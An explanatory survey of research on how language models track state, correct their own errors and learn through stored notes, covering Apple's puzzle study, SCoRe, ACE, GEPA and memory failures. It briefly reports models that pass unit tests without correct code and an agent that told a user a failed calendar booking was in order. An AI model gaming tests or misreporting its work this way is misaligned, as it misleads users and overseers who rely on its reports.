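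Another of their results may have the same explanation. Networks that wrote down only some of the running results, and so had to cover several elements between notes, did no better than chance. He and his colleagues say this agrees with their theory. But a failure of training seems the likelier cause, because a four-layer network in the same study could follow about 30 elements in one pass and should have been able to handle a gap of a few.

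Networks also tend to learn shortcuts that work at the lengths seen in training but fail at longer ones, as *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) notes in a summary of earlier work. Writing out intermediate steps reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved that ordinary training can teach a one-layer transformer to track states step by step. For some puzzles, the skill extended to much longer sequences. For rearrangements of several objects, it reached only a constant multiple of the training length, because many different moves can send an object to the same place and the network's attention spreads over the wrong ones. One remedy was to train the network on its own solutions to longer problems, roughly doubling the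 problem length each round.

When a model is rewarded only for a correct final answer, the choice of training problems can determine whether it learns to reason step by step. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the links of two chains are jumbled together and the model has to find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. If enough of the training problems started near the end of a chain, a simplified transformer learned to follow the chain one link at a time, and this method also worked from distant starting points. Without these easy problems, even an exponentially long training run left its behaviour almost unchanged. The paper's experiments training Qwen language models on mathematics gave results consistent with this.

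Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network updates one internal state after each word. Merrill and colleagues found that a simple recurrent network learns to track rearrangements with a single layer. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) presented the task as computer code that occasionally prints the current state, and some recurrent networks learned it where transformers still failed. But older recurrent networks have to process text in order. Transformers handle all positions of a training document at once, which is a large part of why developers could train them on trillions of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design that is as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits.

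### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, broke down completely on puzzles above a certain size. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one
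- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces change sides
- River Crossing, in which pairs of people share a boat under rules about who may be left with whom
- Blocks World, in which the player rebuilds stacks of blocks

A simulator checked the moves. The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. These models made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

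On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a size that varied with the puzzle and the model, accuracy fell to zero with or without reasoning. As the reasoning models approached that point, they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit solution method did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

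*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the tests failed to separate a model's ability to reason from its ability to write out a long answer. Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At ten tokens a move, a full list fits into 64,000 tokens for 12 disks but not for 13. The *Comment* adds that automatic scoring can overlook puzzles with no solution. In River Crossing, the boat held three people whenever there were four or more pairs. With six or more pairs, no sequence of crossings obeys the rules, so a model could only fail.

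These objections explain the results for the largest towers and the impossible crossings, but they don't explain everything. Checker Jumping needs (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves with *n* pieces of each colour, so 20 of each take only 440 moves, well within the allowance. The *Comment* interprets the shorter reasoning as a sign that the models had some awareness of their limits. That could be right for Hanoi, where the answer is very long, but it is a poor explanation for a puzzle with a short answer.

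A later test by He and colleagues avoids both problems. They told Qwen3 models how an object was oriented, listed a series of rotations, and supplied a table showing what each rotation does to each orientation. Every instance had a solution, and the answer was a single name. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With more than eight rotations, no model was right more than 7.5% of the time, even when it could finish its reasoning.

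The theory of circuits can't explain this collapse, because tiny transformers trained on the same kind of problem made no errors at 128 steps. The larger model had the capacity to look up one entry after another but didn't do so reliably. Its failure is evidence about how it was trained and how accurately it carries out each step, and better training might remove it.

The models in the Apple study date from early 2025 and Qwen3 from the same year, so neither set of breaking points describes the systems of late 2026. A model that can run code can also write a short program to generate a long list of moves. GPT-6 Astra similarly wrote programs to find its way through a maze game.

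### A critique of how the models learn

One can accept that transformers can reason and still object to how they acquire the ability. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that current models lack the human ability to learn on their own, and they propose an architecture with three parts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is also known for arguing separately that small errors accumulate over long outputs.

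System A learns by observing and predicting, as in pre-training on text. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*, which summarises the paper, this kind of learning scales well and finds useful patterns, but it has no connection to action and can't separate correlation from cause. System B learns by acting, as a child learns to walk. It is grounded in real consequences and can discover new solutions, but it needs enormous numbers of attempts.

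In people and animals, perception makes it easier to plan movements, and movement produces informative things to perceive. In today's AI, engineers connect the two by hand. They collect the data, decide when one stage of training ends and another begins, and rebuild the model when it fails in new conditions. Dupoux and colleagues would give these decisions to a component called System M (for "meta-control"). It would monitor signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty, then choose what to attend to, whether to explore, and which way of learning to use.

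System M would stay fixed during an agent's life while Systems A and B kept learning. A process resembling evolution would improve System M over millions of simulated lives by favouring agents that learn quickly in varied surroundings. This would require fast simulators with realistic physics and social behaviour, and new ways to test learning ability. The researchers acknowledge that these challenges are considerable.

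Part of their diagnosis has support from Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on its reasoning models. He says models don't have a very good way to update their knowledge after a failure, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*. He would not call a system AGI unless it could get itself unstuck.

### What the mathematics results answer

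Mathematics is a good test of whether a model with fixed weights can work through difficult problems. In 2026, He and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on problems from the AIME, a demanding American school competition. Replacing the model's written reasoning with filler lowered its accuracy by 82 percentage points on the 2024 problems and 69 points on the 2025 problems, so it must have solved at least 82% and 69% of them with its reasoning intact. When the team left the reasoning empty, the model solved none.

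Larger models could do more in a single pass, but written reasoning helped them about as much as it helped smaller ones. On MATH-500, a broader set of problems, four models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights solved 13% to 33% without their written reasoning, and the largest did best. Written reasoning added another 52 to 60 percentage points across the four models.

Some of the AIME success may reflect memory. Shojaee and colleagues found that the models they tested did worse on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, although human competitors did better on the 2025 problems, which suggests that some older problems were in the training data. But memory alone can't explain why the correct answers disappeared when the written reasoning was removed. When He and colleagues kept only the first quarter of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the 2024 problems, it solved 13%. With half it solved 33%,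 and with three quarters 60%. These rates closely matched how often the answer had already appeared in the part they kept, so the model was working out most of its answers during the reasoning.

So a transformer can solve hard problems that take many steps, even though it can't learn after release. The models tested were open ones well behind the leading systems, so their scores underestimate what the design can do. Anyone who argues that such models only repeat patterns has to explain results like these.

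They do not resolve the main complaint of Dupoux and colleagues. A model that spent an hour on a false approach to a competition problem may try the same approach again tomorrow. School mathematics is also unusually favourable because the problem is fully stated, the answer is either right or wrong, and nothing in the world changes while the model works on it. A robot or a new employee gets later and vaguer feedback, and has to find out which of many actions caused it. Astra's results on unfamiliar games are more relevant, since it had to discover the rules by acting, but those games did not test lasting learning.

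The results are even less relevant to System M. People chose the problems, the rewards and the order of training for all these models, and Ran-Milo and colleagues show how much can depend on those choices. Their transformer learned to follow a chain because the researchers included enough easy examples. A system that managed its own learning would have to notice for itself if such examples were missing.

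## How a model notices and repairs an error during a task

A model that can't manage its own training can still correct some of its errors while it works. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a function that calculates an average. The model writes one, and the surrounding software runs it on several test inputs. An empty list makes the function divide by zero, which produces an error message with a line number. The software adds this message to the context window, and the model writes a second version that handles empty lists.

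In this loop, the model produces an answer, gets a signal that it is wrong, locates the fault, and tries again. Its weights stay the same throughout. In this case the error message supplied the signal and pointed to the fault, so the model only had to make the repair. With a legal argument or a medical question, a model often has only its own review to rely on.

### When a second attempt helps

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A check flags some answers as suspect, and the model tries those questions again and gets half of them right. The table compares a fairly good check with one that flags right and wrong answers equally often.

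| | Fairly good check | Uninformative check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 140 of 200 (70%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Right answers flagged | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Wrong answers that become right | 70 | 30 |
| Right answers that become wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Final accuracy | 83% | 71% |

The uninformative check lowers accuracy because the model starts with four times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to fix. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the trade-off as an exact identity:

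$$p_1 - p_0 = (1 - p_0)\,c - p_0\,\gamma$$

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the accuracy before and after the procedure, *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and *γ* is the share of right answers it makes wrong. With the fairly good check, *c* is 0.35 and *γ* is 0.05.

A model that is already accurate is harder to improve this way. With the same *c* and *γ*, the procedure stops helping once the model is right 87.5% of the time, and it would lower a 95% model to 92%. A better model would probably also do better on its retries, so the real threshold may be higher. Still, at 95% accuracy the procedure helps only if *c* is more than 19 times *γ*, so near-flawless accuracy requires a procedure that almost never spoils a right answer.

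A developer can also use the check as a filter and return only the unflagged answers. In the first case, the model would then answer 780 questions and get 720 right. Its accuracy would be 92%, but it would leave 22% of the questions unanswered.

### Self-review without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to solve problems, review their solutions and answer again, without telling them whether their first answers were right. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89% after two. Reitich points out that only nine of its first answers were wrong, so GPT-4 must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones in the first review.

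The drop was larger on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options were often related to the question, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to review its answer pushed it towards another option. Rewording the request didn't solve the problem. GPT-4-Turbo scored 91.5% on the maths problems without a review and between 88% and 91% with each of three review prompts.

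When the team used the answer key to stop GPT-4 from revising answers that were already right, its accuracy on the maths problems rose to 97.5%. So GPT-4 could repair some of its errors but couldn't tell which answers needed repair. Several earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction because they used the answer key in this way, but a user with a real problem has no answer key. Another study had given the model fuller instructions when asking it to review its answers than in the original request. When the model had the full instructions from the start, it scored 81.8%, and reviewing its answers lowered the score to 75.1%.

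These models are now more than three years old. The study's methods remain more useful than its results, because they tested whether a gain came from correction or from extra help or computation.

### Repeated sampling and second opinions

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a developer can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on school maths from 76.7% with one response to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. Three copies of the model debating one another also produced nine responses but reached only 83.0%.

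Voting removes errors that change from one attempt to the next, but if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, the wrong answer wins the vote. The method also requires answers that a program can compare, such as a final number, so it is hard to apply to an essay.

A second model may make different mistakes from the first, but reading its solutions can also make the first model less accurate. Reitich gave 500 arithmetic problems to two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, and had each solve them again after reading the other's worked solution. Mistral rose from 34.6% to 85.2%, only 1.4 points above the 83.8% that Llama had scored alone. Llama fell to 67.4% after reading Mistral's solutions. Neither model was told to look for errors in the solution it read, and such an instruction might have changed the results.

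Extra material caused similar damage in programming. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the model also received supporting material from another model, it broke 100.

### Training a model to revise

The failures of 2023 left open whether a model could learn to revise well. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections. This didn't work well, because the model either kept changing right answers to wrong ones or learned to change almost nothing.

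They found two causes. The mistakes in the training examples came from an earlier version of the model, and practice correcting those didn't carry over well to the trained model's own mistakes. The model could also earn full reward by giving its best answer first and then not changing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses the model's current mistakes, fixed the first problem but not the second.

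Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, training rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, so the model can't succeed just by improving its first answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

The rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is a positive constant. The model receives the bonus when it corrects a wrong answer and an equal penalty when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Training requires an answer key, but afterwards the model has to detect any errors without one.

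Before SCoRe training, the model's accuracy on 500 competition-style maths problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After training, accuracy rose between attempts, from 60.0% to 64.4%. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which the model did on 15.8% of all problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems it corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, so about six in seven wrong first answers stayed wrong after training. The review prompt included a warning that there might be an error in the solution, which may have encouraged the untrained model to change right answers.

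Results were better in programming, where a model that Kumar and colleagues trained on one set of tasks improved from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts on another set, without seeing any test results. Revision also did better than repeated sampling on maths problems. Voting among 32 solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points when all 32 were independent and by 10.5 points when half were revisions of the other half. Both methods used the same number of solutions, so this comparison avoids the unfairness that Huang and colleagues had criticised.

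### What reasoning models do after "Wait"

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems also produced today's reasoning models, which often write "Wait" and reconsider. Several studies have found that this apparent self-correction rarely changes a wrong answer into a right one.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight open reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They found each point where the reasoning reached a possible answer, then checked whether later reasoning changed it. More than 90% of the later passages confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reasoning after the first possible answer used 17–48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

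The researchers also trained two smaller models on reasoning examples that contained different amounts of reconsideration. More reconsideration in the examples mainly improved the models' first answers, raising their accuracy by an average of 3.75 points, while the gain from later corrections grew by only 0.3 points. But the method counts only corrections made after a complete answer, so it leaves out errors a model fixes earlier, such as an algebra slip halfway through a solution.

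d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in the middle of the reasoning, using more than a million samples. Such changes were rare, did not become more frequent with training and seldom improved accuracy. Forcing the model to reconsider did reliably help when its next-token probabilities indicated high uncertainty. A developer could use this signal to decide when a second look is worth the cost.

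A model sometimes fails to correct an error because it doesn't use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Across 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap.

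Tsui traces the gap to training data. In common collections of chat examples, the typical answer contains no expressions such as "Wait" or "However", whereas the typical example in one collection written by a reasoning model contains 170. But a nudge may help much less with natural errors than with planted ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Catching the rest may require knowledge that the models lack.

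### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Self-review is more likely to work when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the solver must set variables to true or false so that every logical condition holds. Fifty variables allow more than a quadrillion combinations, but checking one combination requires only reading through the conditions.

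*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared SAT with several other tasks, using five models that had no outside feedback. The table gives some of the results. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE is a set of expert-level exam questions. All figures are percentages of the questions in the test.

| Task and model | Before review | After review | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
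|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 2.1 |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 0 |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| HLE, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

On SAT, the models rarely spoiled a right answer, and even a model that was 97% accurate improved. On the exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed many answers with almost no net gain. On average across the five models, review helped on every benchmark, so the blanket conclusion of 2023 no longer holds. But Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with repeated sampling, and part of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

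An outside program can make the check more reliable. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The results don't depend on the model's own assessment of its code, and a failed test often narrows down where the fault is. But the tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include, so the averaging function could pass every test and still fail on a list with a missing value. A model trained or instructed to pass the tests may also find a way to do so without writing correct code.

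If the model also writes the tests, the same misunderstanding can cause errors in both the program and the tests. *ExeCRE* (2026) examined automated methods for correcting code and found that two of them, TextGrad and ConTested, often flagged correct programs as needing changes. These are the false alarms described in the worked example, and the model could introduce an error each time it responds to one.

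Barring a bug, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic, and it identifies the step that fails. But somebody must first translate the problem into the checker's language, and a valid proof of a mistranslated statement doesn't answer the original question. Most questions that people ask a chatbot can't be translated this way.

Even a perfect checker can't supply the right answer. If every retry had an independent 50% chance of success, the error rate in the worked example would fall from 20% to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. In practice, a model that fails once is likely to fail again on the same question. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) tested up to five rounds of self-review and found little consistent improvement after the first. The errors of stronger models may also be harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*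 (2026), calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of the errors of a stronger DeepSeek model, whose mistakes more often came from setting up the problem wrongly.

### Whether failure leaves a model stuck

In a January 2026 podcast interview quoted by The Decoder, former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek criticized current models: "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly." He also claims that they lack a good way to update their knowledge after a failure. According to the episode's description, *Ex-OpenAI Researcher On Why He Left, His Honest AGI Timeline* (2026), he now considers continual learning necessary for AGI.

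One test of the first claim uses rebus puzzles, in which the arrangement of words or pictures suggests a phrase. For example, "stand" written above "I" means "I understand". Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, gave 400 of these puzzles to 11 models and followed each model's visible reasoning. The models corrected between 3.1% and 22.8% of their initially wrong answers, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 6.5%. Even when a model explicitly noted in its reasoning that a clue conflicted with its answer, it made no effective repair in 33–67% of cases, depending on the model.

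The team then restarted two Qwen models from points where they held a wrong answer. Each kept the puzzle and a summary of the clues and the conflict, but not its earlier reasoning. One model then stuck to its wrong answer in 25% of cases, down from 57% when it kept its reasoning, and the other in 9%, down from 48%. But they found the right answer in only 18% and 16% of cases, up from 10% and 11%. They had mostly exchanged one wrong answer for another, and the restart also caused more errors on puzzles they had previously solved.

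This supports Tworek's description, although rebus puzzles are a narrow test. Some failures came from misreading the picture, since giving three models facts about its contents raised their accuracy by 10 to 16 points. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have made corrections that Guo and colleagues could not see, because its visible reasoning averaged only about 105 characters per puzzle.

A clear signal that something is wrong doesn't always help either. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight leading models of the time to supply trick questions that have a tempting wrong answer and do not copy known examples. Other models identified the failures, and the tested models explained what had gone wrong, wrote themselves advice and tried again. The share of acceptable questions rose from 23% to 44%, but after about 81% of the failures that the evaluators had sorted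 by type, the model made the same type of mistake again. For example, a model could explain that it had copied an existing question and then copy another one. Reasoning models had no advantage. The models kept their acceptable questions and retried only the failures, so the score could not fall, which makes the rise to 44% less impressive.

Other results count against Tworek's first claim. In the SAT experiments, models repaired many errors when they could check an answer against explicit conditions. GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games is stronger evidence, because a model that became hopeless after its first few failures couldn't have worked out the rules by trial and error. Astra appeared months after the interview, so Tworek may have been right about the models he knew. His claim now best fits cases where feedback is vague or the model misread the problem from the start.

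His second claim is much stronger, since in none of these tests did a failure during the task change the model's weights.

### When the session ends

Suppose a coding assistant spends an afternoon on a bug in a company's payment software. It rejects four explanations, finds that two programs use different time zones, and writes a fix that passes the tests. The company keeps the fixed code, but the rejected explanations, the error messages and the reasoning that led to the time zones are lost unless the assistant's software saves them as notes.

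If a similar fault appears in the company's invoicing software the next day, the model may work through the same four wrong explanations. A general habit of revising, such as the one SCoRe trains, does last because training stored it in the weights before release, but it includes no information about this company's time zones.

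## Learning through stored notes while the weights stay fixed

The software running the coding assistant that traced a payment bug to mismatched time zones could save the lesson as a note: "If payment dates are a day off, compare the time zones of the two programs first." The next day, a model with the same weights could read the note and skip the four wrong explanations. A store of notes outside the weights is called an external memory.

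### From an episode to a lesson

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, describe a complete cycle of this kind for an agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. Their agent serves a bank's customers, and it learns from a conversation in four steps:

1. When the conversation is over, the agent finds out whether it handled the request correctly. It then writes a rule of the form "WHEN the customer's situation is this, THEN take these actions".
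2. Spark checks the rule for malicious or worthless content, merges it with any duplicate, and stores it with a title and a question that a future agent might ask when it needs the rule.
3. In a later conversation, the agent searches the store by describing the new customer's request. Spark returns the rules that match best, favouring those that earlier agents rated as useful.
4. The rules enter the context window as ordinary text. The agent's instructions tell it to follow a verified rule or explain why the rule doesn't apply.

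The agent can't save anything in the middle of a conversation, which keeps a confident mistake out of the store. After a failure, the feedback determines what the agent may write. If it learns only that the outcome was wrong, it has to write a warning about what to avoid, because it doesn't know what would have worked.

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This works much like searching an external memory, except that the collection doesn't change when the model makes a mistake. An agent that misreads the bank's refund policy on Monday will find the same page on Tuesday and may misread it again. With an external memory, it can also find a note about Monday's mistake.

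### Ninety-seven banking tasks

Tablan and colleagues measured how much such notes add to document search. In each of 97 tasks, the agent talked to a simulated bank customer, played by GPT-5.2, and made changes in a database. It had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and it succeeded if the database ended in the correct state.

The control version searched the documents and kept no notes. Another version kept notes and was told after each conversation only whether it was right or wrong. The version with corrections also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Every version went through all 97 tasks four times, completing each round before starting the next.

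| Model and version | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, documents only | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large, notes from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, notes from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, documents only | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, notes from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet's notes | 28.9% | 51 |
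| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's notes | 31.4% | 46 |

With Mistral Large, an open model, the verdict alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times the control's, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Corrections also helped Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 5, which the team did not test with verdicts alone because of the cost. The gains appeared after the first round. With corrections, Mistral solved 9 tasks in the first round and 18, 16 and 23 in the next three, while Sonnet rose from 26 to 48.

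For the last two rows of the table, the team froze the notes that each model had built from corrections and gave them to the other model. Both models did better than with documents alone. Mistral scored 28.9% with Sonnet's notes, up from 24% in its last round with its own notes.

These were favourable conditions. The feedback was always right, whereas feedback from real customers can be late, missing or wrong. The same tasks also came back, so an agent could improve just by storing the answers. Each version ran only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

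Tablan and colleagues argue against this last interpretation. They say that the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation. They also say that notes full of shortcuts specific to one model would not have helped another. The second argument is weak because the agent had to copy the correct actions word for word from the supplied solution after a failure, and the software rejected any rule that left out an important value. Any model can use an answer in that form. With Sonnet's notes, Mistral solved two tasks in three out of four attempts, although Sonnet had failed both in all twelve of its own attempts. The right actions probably came from the corrections rather than from anything Sonnet had worked out.

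In the first round, the agent's store already held lessons from most of the other tasks by the time it reached the later ones, yet both models did about as well as their controls. Tablan and colleagues suggest that there was little to carry over because each task depends on its own rule. The experiment therefore shows that notes can make the same errors rarer, but it doesn't show that they help with related errors, which learning from a mistake also requires. The notes did no clear harm on tasks the model could already solve. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral had solved with documents alone, it still solved 11 with verdicts and 10 with corrections, a loss small enough to be chance.

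### Lessons that help with new tasks

Other methods have produced written lessons that help with questions the system has not seen before. One is GEPA, or Genetic-Pareto (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, *GEPA*, 2025), which improves a system's prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every task. GEPA runs the current prompt on a few training examples and records the model's reasoning, its use of tools and any comments from the grader, such as an error message from a program that failed to run. A language model then reads this record, works out which instructions caused the failures, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same examples, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool of candidates.

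For the next round, GEPA chooses among the prompts in the pool that achieved the top score on at least one example, and it more often picks those that lead on many. This preserves a prompt that has solved an unusual problem even if it has a lower average score. In a test on four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this selection method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the system always revised the prompt with the best average.

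One of the prompts was for a system that searches twice before answering a question. The original instruction told the model to write a second search query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's much longer version explains that the first search often covers only part of the question and that the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

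This kind of revision raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on six sets of test questions from 53.0 to 65.2, and its score on the two-search task from 38 to 69. GEPA wrote the prompts without using the test questions, so the lessons carried over to new cases. They also carried over between models, since prompts written with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. On five of the six tasks, GEPA with Qwen3 8B beat a form of reinforcement learning that changes the weights. However, a developer has to supply graded examples and run the process, so GEPA is closer to training before deployment than to learning during use.

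Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Context Engineering* that methods favouring short prompts can leave out details an agent needs. Their system, ACE, maintains a "playbook", a long list of separate entries that might describe a useful strategy, a concept or a common mistake. Each entry has an identifying number and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful.

A language model plays three roles in ACE. As the Generator, it attempts a task and marks which playbook entries helped or misled it. As the Reflector, it examines the attempt and extracts lessons. As the Curator, it turns those lessons into short new entries. An ordinary program then adds these to the playbook, so the model never rewrites the whole thing. Another step removes entries that closely repeat the meaning of others.

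Zhang and colleagues chose this design after seeing an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, lose nearly all its notes. In that system, the model rewrote all its notes after each task. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

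On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 42.4 on average without an ACE playbook. When it started with an empty playbook and added to it while working through the test tasks, it scored 56.1. It had no answer key and learned from signals such as whether its code ran. Each task came up only once, so the gain can't have come from reusing a stored answer to the same task. This is better evidence of learning from related errors than the banking experiment provides.

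The right length for such notes seems to depend on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, ACE beat GEPA by 59.4 to 46.4 on AppWorld when both learned from training examples. But they accept that brief instructions often work better for some question-answering tasks, including the one with two searches. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) introduces a later method that also revises the procedure for writing the notes. Its notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task, and the method reportedly needed 4.8 times fewer practice runs than ACE.

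### How notes mislead an agent

All these methods depend on feedback. Zhang and colleagues also tested ACE on labelling terms in financial documents, where there is no program to run and so no error message. When the system had no correct answers to learn from, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. It couldn't tell which of its answers were wrong, so it added unreliable lessons to its playbook.

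Even a reliable verdict doesn't reveal which action caused a failure. An agent that fails after 30 actions has to guess where it went wrong, and it may write down the wrong guess. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that had to examine an object under a lamp. According to a stored rule, the task was finished once the object was next to the lit lamp. The record of the original attempt contradicted the rule, but the agent saw only the rule and failed a task it could solve without notes.

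Lee and colleagues collected 355 such failures, all on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without notes. A language model acting as judge traced 184 of them, or 52%, to a note the agent had followed:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The note was wrong | 70 |
| The note was valid, but for a different situation | 41 |
| The agent misused a valid note | 45 |
| The agent followed one note when the store held a better one | 28 |
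| No visible link to any note | 171 |

An agent can store the right lesson and still fail to use it, as happened in the 28 cases of overlooked notes. A search can miss a useful rule because the new request is worded differently, or the agent may not search at all. When several notes match, they can also give conflicting advice. Under Spark's instructions, the agent should handle one such case by combining two similar rules into one that states when each applies.

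Agents also fail by chance, as the last row of the table shows. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without notes, it failed in 9.7% of attempts at tasks it had usually solved before. With their notes the figure was 6.5%, so the notes prevented more of these failures than they caused. It fell to 4.5% when they linked each note to the record of the attempt behind it and encouraged the agent, in its instructions, to check that record when in doubt. The average score across eight sets of tasks was 79.5 without notes, 87.0 with notes and 90.2 with linked notes.

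An agent can relearn a wrong rule after the rule has been deleted from its notes. Suppose it wrongly concludes that it must restart a program before every test. It follows the rule in later tasks, some of which succeed. Even if the rule is then deleted, the agent may review those successes and conclude again that restarting is necessary. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They found links between earlier and later faulty rules that fit this explanation but do not prove it.

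Their remedy stores only records of past attempts and whether each attempt succeeded. For each new task, the agent draws fresh advice from the relevant records if it needs any, then discards the advice. Wang and colleagues compared this design with three other memory designs, using three models on three sets of tasks, and it did best in eight of the nine combinations. Simply storing records also beat storing rules in seven of the nine, although some differences were small.

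The harm from bad rules depended heavily on the model. On household tasks, a method that stores rules reduced Llama 4 Scout's success rate from 29% to 7% but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70% to 88%. This may be why studies using different models disagree about whether stored rules help.

A rule can also be correct when the agent writes it and become wrong later. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, let agents use a tool successfully and then changed how it worked without announcing the change. In one case, a calendar service renamed the field for an event's participants from "attendees" to "guests". The agent had a tool description with the new name but kept using the old one. The service accepted the request and saved an event with no participants, and the agent told the user that everything was in order.

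In some tests, the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Six models succeeded in 63% of these tasks with no experience and in 100% with valid experience. With experience that a change had made outdated, they succeeded in only 23%. The problem occurred with conversation histories, notes and saved programs, though it was less severe with notes than with histories.

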